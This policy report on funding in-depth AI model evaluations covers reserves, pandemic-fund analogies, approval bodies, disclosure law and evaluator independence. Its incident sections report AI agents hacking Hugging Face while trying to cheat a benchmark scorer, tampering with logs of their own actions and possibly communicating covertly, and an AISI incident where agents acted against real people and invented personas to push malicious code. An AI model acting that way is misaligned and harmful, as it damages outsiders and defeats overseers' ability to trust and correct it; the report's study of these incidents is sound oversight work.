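In a quiet year, two of the 20 models set off the trigger. The first step clears one of them, and the other goes on to red-teaming, which finds nothing serious. The reserve pays out £650,000, leaving £2.35 million. Of this, £1.5 million carries over and £850,000 goes to new methods. That brings the following year's budget for new methods to £1.85 million, which is enough for a full laboratory trial.

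Suppose instead that the evaluator has three alarming models in its first year, when no money has carried over. Each needs all three steps. The first arrives in February and uses £1.2 million. Two false alarms in spring cost £150,000 each, leaving £1.5 million. When the second alarming model arrives in June, the evaluator can spend only £1 million on it because of the October rule, so its human study must be £200,000 smaller than planned. The third arrives in October and gets the remaining £500,000, which covers longer runs and red-teaming but no human study.

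| | Quiet year | Three alarms in the first year | Three alarms after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve at the start | £3 million | £3 million | £4.5 million |
| Spent on false alarms | £650,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Spent on alarming models | None | £2.7 million | £3.6 million |
| Reserve left at the end | £2.35 million | None | £600,000 |
| Needed work without funding | None | £900,000 | None |

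If unspent money carried over from a quiet year, the same three models would all get their full evaluations, so the rule for unspent money matters as much as the size of the reserve. Without a carry-over, the evaluator would have to ask for £900,000 more or leave the third model's human study undone. If the study were left undone, the developer could keep precautionary safeguards on the model until somebody paid for the study.

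The scheme also assumes that the alarms are spread over the year. If all three came in the same month, 20 staff could hardly run three in-depth evaluations at once, and the retainers would secure only some of the extra help they would need.

The funder could instead spend the £3 million reserve on 12 more permanent staff. They would be more useful than unspent money in a year with few alarms, and could do much of the elicitation when there are many. But their salaries would leave nothing for the participants, laboratories and outside experts that the later steps need. The choice depends on how often alarms occur. If the reserve runs out two years in a row, in-depth evaluation has become routine work, and the funder should move some of it into the standing budget.

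## Does money released on a trigger arrive in time?

With a reserve and short approval deadlines, an evaluator could start spending within days of a model setting off a trigger. But getting trained staff, working tests and access to models can take months or years, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime.

### Months between models, years to prepare

Frontier models now come out a few months apart. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 4.7 in April and 5 in July. A model can also improve without a new release. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. The newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier one, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

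Governments need much longer than that to equip an evaluator. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and in late November Congress still hadn't settled CAISI's 2027 budget. Active Site's laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Access can take longer still. CAISI dates from 2023 and made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

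Hiring times are harder to estimate, partly because they depend on politics as well as pay. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in November the centre had no permanent leader. Suppose an evaluator needs six months to recruit, vet and train a tester. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, then by the time the tester starts work, models will be completing tasks nearly three times as long as when recruitment began.

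AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the four-month figure as one of several estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

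If task length doubles every four months, tasks become eight times as long over a budget year. Under AISI's power law, tokens rise with task length to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so each task would need about four to eight times as many tokens.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Task length after a year | Tokens per task after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.1 to 2.8 times |
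| AISI's cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 3.5 to 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 8 times | 4.3 to 8 times |

Falling prices could offset this. Gundlach and colleagues found that a given level of performance was becoming five to ten times cheaper each year. If token prices fell that fast, the cost per task at a four-month doubling time would end the year between 57% lower and 60% higher. But evaluators have to test the newest models, and developers don't have to cut the price of those.

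All these estimates are rough. AISI fitted its cyber trend to a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger problem is that only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. AISI therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted, were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

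Looking at a single budget year also understates the problem, because officials write their requests well in advance. The White House prepared CAISI's 2027 request before Mythos Preview came out, and the money would have to last until the end of September 2027. Over those 18 months, a four-month doubling time would make tasks about 23 times as long. A trend extrapolated that far isn't very reliable, but keeping the budget flat also means forecasting that testing won't get more expensive.

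### Mythos Preview in two countries

IFP says the US government was largely unprepared for Mythos Preview, despite more than a year of warnings that models were nearing this level of cyber capability. In the days after the release, the White House hastily set up a multi-agency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to the model.

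Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos Preview before its release. It already had a test called The Last Ones and had run older models on it, so it could compare the new model with predecessors going back to GPT-4o, several of them tested with up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses, so it had a way to get its findings to the people who needed them.

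An emergency grant to CAISI that April would have bought only some of this. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens, $1 million would have paid for about 100,000 runs. The grant would not have given the cybersecurity agency access to the model, and it could not have provided earlier results for comparison unless CAISI had already built the test.

However, money doesn't explain everything that went wrong in Washington. IFP gives this account to argue for a larger CAISI budget, and some of the confusion may have come from poor coordination. CAISI also has some of the government's strongest technical staff. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the administration's export controls took the model offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. A permanent institute can therefore produce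 results in time without much effect on what officials decide.

Britain could not predict the jump either, even with a permanent institute. If the length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every eight months, it would have been about 1.5 times as great in April as in November. Doubling every 4.7 months would have made it about 2.1 times as great. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI recognised the jump because it had a long series of comparable results, but the tests behind those results were nearly too easy for the new models. It is now building harder simulated networks, including some with active defences.

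### The pandemic fund that paid by formula

Triggered funding for AI evaluations has almost no track record. Public health is the closest comparison, because late help is also worth much less there and funders have tried releasing money both by formula and by judgement.

In 2014, donors were slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. The World Bank therefore launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 to get money to the world's poorest countries before an outbreak became a pandemic. The facility's "cash window" held donations that a steering body could release at its discretion. Its "insurance window" could pay up to $425 million, of which $320 million came from bonds and the rest from contracts with insurers. Bond investors received high interest, funded by donors, and agreed to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions.

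For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold together:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- The running total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible for World Bank lending.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
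- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

Meenan explains in *The future of pandemic financing* that investors required an objective and legally watertight description of when they would lose their money. Case counts are volatile early in an outbreak, so the 12-week wait was probably meant to give a more stable picture. Extra conditions also made a payout less likely, which kept down the cost of the insurance, but they made the formula hard to understand and gave it more ways to fail. Meenan thinks that if the reported case numbers had followed a slightly different path, COVID-19 might not have triggered a payment.

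#### Ebola, 2018 to 2020

The first big test was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that killed almost 2,300 people. The insurance window paid nothing because the bond terms required 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only four. The cash window provided $50 million in 2019, more than the $45 million that the insurance would have released at 250 deaths if the disease had spread as the terms required.

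Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist and the best-known critic of the bonds, argued that the Bank had to make payouts unlikely in order to attract investors. She also argued that it didn't need investors, because it already had billions of dollars it could use in emergencies. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, compared the scheme to insuring his toaster, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

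Mukesh Chawla, who coordinated the facility for the Bank, replied that it was working as designed and that the insurance was fairly cheap for its type (Financial Advisor, *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven’t Paid Out*). Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) partly agree in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*. They point out that the Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries, so critics should have objected more to its coverage than to its trigger.

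That is a fair reading of the contract, but the main objection remains that the Bank wanted to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics and bought insurance that paid only after an outbreak had crossed a border. An AI fund would make the same mistake if it paid for in-depth evaluation only after a model had caused harm in several places.

#### COVID-19

In 2020 the insurance did pay out. The table counts from 31 December 2019, the start of the outbreak under the bond terms.

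| Date in 2020 | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | The 12-week wait ended | 84 |
| 9 April | Earliest date on which the rules could have released money | 100 |
| 17 April | An independent firm reported that the outbreak had met every condition | 108 |
| 27 April | The steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money had reached them | 274 |

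More than half of the total delay came after the trigger, although critics have concentrated on the trigger itself. The steering body took ten days to divide up the money, and completing the transfers took another five months. A fund for AI evaluations could lose time in the same way if it waited until after an alarm to choose an evaluator, agree a contract and arrange secure computers.

When the trigger was met, the countries the Bank served had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. The Bank could argue that this was early for those countries, but Meenan responds that the cases came from 59 countries, so there were clear signs of a severe crisis well before then.

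Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, less than the facility paid out. But that was partly luck, because COVID-19 met the payout conditions only three months before the cover expired. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the campaign group Global Health Advocates that the insurance cost $39 million a year in premiums and fees, for an expected payout of about $20 million a year. The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

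Waiting is expensive in an epidemic because the cost of the response grows with the number of cases. WHO estimated in 2014 that responding to Ebola would have cost $5 million in the first month. Three months later the figure was $71 million, and a month after that $490 million. The cost of evaluating an AI model doesn't rise that fast, but a late evaluation may still be of little use because the developer will already have released the model and perhaps its successor.

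The facility's failure is limited evidence against simple triggers. Much of the facility's complexity came from the need to satisfy outside investors, who lost money whenever the insurance paid. A government that puts its own money in a reserve has no such investors and can use a single test score as its trigger. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* similarly recommends simpler rules and smaller, more frequent payments for pandemics, while acknowledging that this would cost more.

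### The fund that pays on judgement

Staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) decide whether an emergency needs money from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies without using a formula. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* reports that they often release the money within 24 hours.

Funds that release money on a trigger can also pay before anyone knows how serious the problem is. In May 2026 WHO released $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness in Cape Verde, according to WHO's *Allocations*. On 15 May it released $500,000 for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two days before it declared the outbreak a global emergency. On 19 May it released another $3.4 million for the Congo and Uganda. The Ebola payments are an example of staged allocation, with a small first payment and a larger one within days.

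WHO can move this quickly partly because the sums are small. In 2025 it divided almost $30 million among 24 emergencies, an average of about $1.2 million each. The money covers the first days of the response, until larger donors pay. An evaluation fund could similarly pay for the first two weeks of extra testing while officials decide whether to approve a longer study.

But WHO has struggled to refill the fund. It released $51.5 million in 2024 and $29.6 million in 2025. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2025) reports donor contributions of $22 million for 2024, and its annual report for 2025, *Contingency fund for emergencies*, reports $10.6 million for 2025. Over the two years, WHO released $48.5 million more than donors contributed.

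The fund started 2026 with $19.5 million. In the first half of the year WHO released a little over $10 million, compared with nearly $19 million in the same period of 2025. Staff may well have been holding money back, because WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) calls the balance "critically low", though fewer urgent requests could also explain the drop. Contributions had recovered to $19.5 million by mid-November, which is still less than WHO released in either of the two previous years.

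Even a fast payment does little good if there are too few trained people to use it. A WHO emergency director for the Eastern Mediterranean told the World Health Assembly that her region had lost half its emergency workforce, according to Health Policy Watch's *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies as States Vote on Attacks*.

### Permanent staff or a reserve?

*Pandemic bonds* (Jonas, 2019) argues for spending the money on permanent capacity, because disease surveillance and diagnostic laboratories do more to reduce the threat than new financing schemes. It cites World Bank analyses that put the annual return on such investment in poor countries at 25% to 88%. Those returns don't apply to AI, but part of the reasoning does. Laboratories and surveillance teams detect outbreaks and make emergency money more useful when it arrives. The World Bank's facility couldn't fund either until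 a country already had an outbreak.

The argument for a reserve is that nobody knows in advance what expertise an evaluator will need. A team of cyber specialists can't run a biology trial at short notice, and it would be wasteful to keep 150 participants and a laboratory waiting for a trigger. Permanent salaries also take up money that an evaluator may need for computing if models improve faster than expected.

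A funder can decide whether to pay for a resource from a permanent budget or a reserve by comparing how long the resource takes to obtain with how much warning the trigger gives. With a four-month doubling time, a trigger at a quarter of the danger level gives eight months' warning. If hiring takes six months, the evaluator could just about have someone ready in time. A year's warning would require a trigger at an eighth of the danger level, and two years' warning would require one at one sixty-fourth. Models would pass such a low trigger so early that the reserve would in practice become a permanent budget.

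By this standard, evaluators can buy compute late. They can buy tokens within hours if the developer allows the queries, and can rent computers to run open-weight models. They can bring in contractors and trial participants within weeks if they have already agreed terms and written the protocol.

Evaluators can't get trained staff as soon as money is released. A new recruit may know a lot about biology or hacking, but still has to learn how to get the most out of a model and how to tell a real failure from a broken test. Evaluators also need test results from earlier models, which they can't always collect later because a developer may have withdrawn or changed those models.

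Access and trust are the hardest to get quickly. A developer is probably more willing to show an unreleased model to people who have handled earlier ones safely. In May 2026, AISI and CAISI both announced agreements with Microsoft within weeks of Mythos Preview's release, which suggests that a crisis can speed up access. However, both institutes had been testing other companies' models for some time, and the talks with Microsoft may have begun before the crisis. A new evaluator with only a grant would probably have waited longer.

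Funders should therefore pay permanently for a core of testers, up-to-date tests and the work of maintaining access, and keep the reserve for compute, contractors and participants. They also need to increase the reserve over time. The £10 million scheme set aside £150,000 per model for longer runs and better elicitation. If each task needed four to eight times as many tokens a year later and frontier prices stayed the same, the compute portion of that sum would cover only an eighth to a quarter as many tasks. A funder could avoid this shortfall by promising a number of full-length runs instead of a fixed amount of money.

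## Who decides that need has been shown, and what must be reported?

The £10 million scheme gave "whoever approves the spending" five working days to object to red-teaming and ten to approve a human study, but did not specify who the approver should be. It could be a board inside the developer, a government institute such as AISI, a panel appointed by the funder, or an outside body of experts.

### One request, four possible reviewers

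Suppose an evaluator has spent the first £150,000 evaluating a new model. The model's success rate on cyber tasks is still rising at 50 million tokens, and the evaluator wants the next £350,000 for expert red-teaming. The table compares how each kind of reviewer would probably handle that request over a full review.

| Step | Developer's internal board | Government institute | Funder's panel | Outside expert body |
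|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | From the company's own testers | From its own testers or another agency | From any evaluator it funds | From its members, or from evaluators with a concern |
| Evidence | Everything the company has | What the developer shares, plus classified knowledge of attackers | What the evaluator may pass on | Published results and anything it has the power to request |
| Reviewer's main weakness | Wants to release the model | Answers to politicians | May not understand the tests | Has no money to spend |
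| Deadline | Hours or days | Days | Days with members on call, otherwise weeks | Often weeks |
| Decision and reasons | Usually private | Public or classified | Sent to the evaluator | Often public, but only advice |
| Appeal | To the chief executive or directors | To a minister or court | To the funder's trustees | To the body itself, with new evidence |
| Report on the results | To management, with a summary in the system card | To ministers, with a public summary if they allow it | To the funder | To whoever asked for its advice |
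| Next decision | Release, restrict or test further | Test further or advise other agencies | Pay for the next step or stop | Repeat, change or withdraw its warning |

The developer's board can decide fastest and sees the most evidence, but it would have to decide whether to pay for a test that could delay its own product. A government institute has no product to sell, but it may have little power. Transformer points out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI, the US institute.

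A funder could avoid some of these weaknesses by splitting the decision in two. Outside experts would decide whether the result needs further investigation, and the funder's panel would decide whether the investigation is worth £350,000. If the panel makes both decisions, it can call the evidence weak when the real problem is a shortage of money. Separate decisions would also leave a record of every case in which experts found a need and the funder didn't pay, which would help whoever next sets the size of the reserve.

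In the example, two specialists from a standing list could spend the first two working days checking whether luck or a faulty test might explain the result. The developer could use the same two days to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend allowing companies to do in audits, but it would have no vote. The panel would then have the remaining three days to decide. If it refuses, it should explain in writing what evidence would have changed its mind, so that the evaluator knows whether to run more tests or drop the matter.

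Evaluators need a quick way to appeal refusals, because a wrong refusal could leave a dangerous model unexamined. Someone who took no part in the first decision should decide the appeal, perhaps within five working days. Approvals don't need an appeal process, because a wrong one costs at most £350,000 and the funder can still stop before the next payment.

The developer may object that the access the evaluator wants would expose trade secrets. A funder can't settle that dispute because it has no power to order access, but a regulator may have that power.

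### The European Union's legal route

The European Union has written much of this procedure into law. Article 90 of the AI Act concerns the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the EU's AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- A general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union.
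- A model meets the conditions for being classed as posing systemic risk.

The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a point of contact at the developer. The panel can include information it has gathered itself. If it needs more information, it can ask the European Commission to demand this from the developer under Article 91.

The Commission then decides whether to act, after informing a board of representatives from the member states. Article 92 allows the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting that board. It can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the developer's documents haven't settled the question. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel, so it doesn't have to wait for one.

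Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the evaluation. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. These fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

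This arrangement separates the experts who issue alerts from the officials who decide how to respond. It also provides a legal right to access, which no grant can buy. But Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The article sets no deadline for a response, does not require the Commission to explain a decision to do nothing, and provides no money for the evaluation.

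The AI Office may also need outside help to design its tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and gives the AI Office as an example of an institute that ran tests others had designed. Appointing experts could fill this gap, although an expert who helped write an alert may want the evaluation to confirm it. The Commission could reduce that risk by including experts who took no part in the alert.

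There seems to be no public sign that anyone has used either article. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. Article 90 doesn't require the panel or the Commission to publish an alert, so the public may not learn of the first one.

Article 92 might not have helped much after the break-in at Hugging Face, even if its powers had started a month earlier. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, so the AI Office might have had the right to examine that model but not the internal one.

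### Six days at OpenAI

No legal procedure governed the outside inquiry into that break-in. OpenAI and the investigators negotiated the terms themselves on 29 July 2026, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes them in unusual detail.

They agreed on seven questions. The first five were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. The sixth was whether the agents had worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark the agents were attempting, had contributed to their behaviour.

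The terms excluded several questions that METR had said such an inquiry should answer, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the changes it planned to make.

OpenAI originally invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Tokens they could use per minute |
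|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the intrusion | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same set, with answers about how OpenAI had chosen it | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | Another 1,196, partly overlapping, from agents that had used the main message board | 400 million |

Both extra visits followed a draft in which the investigators raised questions or described gaps in the data. This staged allocation of access greatly improved the evidence. A sample chosen for signs of intrusion can't show what share of the agents took part in the attack. With the larger set, the investigators could estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

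They also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to cheat that would work on any task. In roughly 7% of transcripts, agents tampered with the record of their own actions, though only in small tests.

METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the AI agents that read them produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

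OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had over 100. The investigators responded by stating on the first page that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

That statement is useful and takes little work to write, so other evaluators should copy it. But it covers only what the investigators were allowed to look at, and a developer that chooses the questions has less need to redact the answers. The investigators also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

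#### What a funder could have done next

Suppose a foundation had read the inquiry's findings in September and had $1 million for follow-up work. It would have had good reason to pay for tests of whether agents find hidden ways to communicate, and for better methods of checking what AI analysts say about long transcripts. It might also have paid someone to remove ExploitGym's impossible tasks, which its creators estimate make up 30–40% of the total.

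The foundation would have learned nothing about whether OpenAI's fixes worked. It also shouldn't have paid immediately for a study of how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The foundation should have set money aside and released it only once OpenAI had agreed to provide the access investigators needed.

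### What developers and evaluators have to disclose

Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't count as one because it took place during an evaluation and didn't physically hurt anyone.

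New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report incidents. The shorter deadline won't help with any event that falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

A funder also needs to know how thorough the evaluations were. The main laws and standards differ a lot in what they require on that point:

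| Rule or standard | Status | Who gets the information | What it covers on access, compute and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard for third-party evaluations | Whoever relies on the evaluation | Sets minimum conditions for all three |
| Audit cards | Proposed reporting format | Readers of the evaluation | Level and type of access |
| EU model report | Part of the code of practice | The AI Office | Access and other resources given to internal and external evaluators |
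| SB 53 | In force | The public | Only how far third-party evaluators were involved |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The public and the state | Similar to SB 53 |

AEF-1 is the most useful of these for a funder. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended queries to the model, enough compute to explore and repeat their tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. A funder could require evaluators to state briefly how far they met each condition. The Hugging Face inquiry would do well on compute but badly on access to the main model, and its investigators would have to say that they controlled their methods but not their scope.

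The EU model report is the strongest of the binding or semi-binding documents, but it goes to the AI Office, and developers have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under SB 53, the public gets a summary of the developer's risk assessments but no figures on how much work went into them, so a reader can't tell whether a test allowed 1 million tokens per task or 50 million.

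A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by requiring frontier developers to have a licensed auditor. CAISI would license and oversee the auditors. However, Transformer reports that the draft wouldn't force a company to follow its auditor's recommendations, and its sponsors have not introduced it in full.

When reporting laws fall short, a court can sometimes obtain the information later. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also argues the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the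 company has not been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

The state may learn a lot from this lawsuit. But Bonta filed it four months after the break-in, too late to help a funder who had to choose in August which tests to pay for.

### When an evaluator can't publish

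In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources. The halt was supposed to last while the administration implemented a new executive order. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies.

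Five months later it still wasn't publishing results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that members of Congress had been asking why since August. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the administration had also announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not release it to the public. Outsiders therefore couldn't see the standard or the results.

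The officials had a reason to want tighter control, since an assessment that describes exactly what a model can do might help someone misuse it. Some also wanted national-security agencies to have a bigger say in evaluation. But a complete halt also covers information of little use to an attacker, such as how many models CAISI tested, how long it spent on each and whether the developers cooperated.

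Congress is the funder most directly affected, because it still has to settle CAISI's 2027 budget. Developers' documents provide one of the few public clues to CAISI's recent work. Transformer found that, in system cards for several 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities but didn't credit CAISI with any.

Without a report on what CAISI found with the last $10 million, Congress has no good way to choose between at least three possibilities. CAISI may have found little because it had too little money, in which case a larger budget would help. It may have found a lot and kept it secret, in which case the budget may be adequate. Or it may have found a lot that nobody acted on, in which case it needs more authority before it needs more money.

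In the November story, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, so the staff who write an assessment should keep a copy that the officials who receive it can't change.

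Congress could write a reporting requirement into CAISI's funding. CAISI would have to send the committees that fund it a full account of each in-depth evaluation within a fixed time, in classified form if necessary, even if the administration didn't allow it to publish anything. Congress already handles secret intelligence budgets through classified documents. The requirement wouldn't help outside researchers, but it would let the committees see what their funding produced.

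### How much should evaluators publish?

Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a list of the laboratory steps at which a model gives beginners the most help. Sometimes even publishing the main finding is dangerous, because attackers can learn from it which model to use.

But when results are kept secret, developers can't fix a weakness they don't know they share, and outsiders can't check whether the evaluator did good work. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide results that are merely embarrassing.

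AISI's *Incident Report* is a good example of how to publish a hazardous result. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. They found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

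Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users the agent had contacted. AISI then released the number of runs, the models involved, a description of the most serious behaviour and an account of its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access without monitoring them, and some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its rules. AISI also plans an independent review by METR.

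Anyone about to pay for similar cyber tests would learn from this to budget for live monitoring and tighter network controls first, and an attacker would learn little. AISI had an advantage over the investigators at OpenAI, though, because it was describing its own mistakes and needed less permission to do so.

Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the company's leaders and, in some cases, to regulators. This works only if someone other than the developer can settle disputes about what to remove. The evaluator could write the first draft, the developer could mark proposed cuts and give reasons, and a government institute with security clearance could rule on any disputed cuts.

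The reason for a redaction should also affect how long it lasts. The evaluator can publish a passage describing a security flaw once the developer has fixed the flaw. A trade secret may have to stay out of the public version for much longer, but the funder can often read it under a confidentiality agreement. Dangerous biological details may never be safe to release. The evaluator can still publish how much money, compute and time it used, since these figures are rarely hazardous.

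### What to put in a request and a closing report

A request for more money has to be short enough to write and review within days. It should contain at least:

- the model, its exact version and the result that set off the trigger;
- the work already done, including the token budget, number of attempts, tools and depth of access, and how the failed runs ended;
- other explanations for the result, such as luck, leaked answers or a faulty test;
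- the question the new work would answer, and what the developer or regulator would do differently for each possible answer;
- the money, staff, compute, access and time needed, and which of these the evaluator has already secured;
- any financial ties between the evaluator and the developer.

The fourth item is the most important. If the evaluator can't name a decision that would change, the work may still be good research, but the evaluator should compete for money from the methods budget rather than draw on the reserve.

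The closing report should be due soon after the work ends, perhaps within 20 working days. It should contain:

- the answer to the original question and how confident the evaluator is in it, including when the answer is "nothing found" or "still unclear";
- the money, compute, access and time actually used, compared with the request;
- any change to the plan, and who asked for it;
- what the developer or government removed or ruled out of scope, and whether it mattered to the conclusions;
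- anything that went wrong during the test, including harm to outsiders;
- the changes to the model or its use that would make the findings out of date;
- a recommendation to stop, continue or try a different method.

The funder would then have ten working days to decide on the next step and give its reasons. If the evaluator doesn't deliver the closing report, it gets no further payment for that model, unless someone else blocked the report. Stopping payment in that case would let anyone who dislikes the evaluator's findings end the work by blocking a report. The funder should instead record who blocked it and ask them for the report directly.

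## Can evaluators be paid without losing their independence?

Staged funding gives evaluators two reasons to slant their findings. Whoever releases the next payment can withhold it after an unwelcome report, which discourages evaluators from writing one. Evaluators also have a reason to find worrying results if those results release more money.

Suppose an outside organisation does the testing in the £10 million scheme and keeps 15% of each payment to cover rent, management and staff between projects. It has spent the first £150,000 on a model, and the results are borderline. If it reports that the model needs more testing, it gets £350,000 for red-teaming and, say, a 50% chance of another £700,000 for a human study. That averages £700,000, of which it would keep £105,000. If it reports that the model looks safe, it gets nothing more.

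Now suppose the developer pays, through a contract worth £1 million a year that both sides expect to last three more years. If the evaluator again keeps 15%, that share would come to £450,000 over the three years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator £90,000 on average.

These two sums are close, but the incentives don't cancel out. When a developer pays in stages, the evaluator earns most by reporting that the results are still unclear, and worrying enough to justify another test but not enough to embarrass the developer. This can happen without anyone lying, because evaluators make dozens of judgement calls, such as which failed runs to repeat, and each one can be slightly biased towards the more profitable answer.

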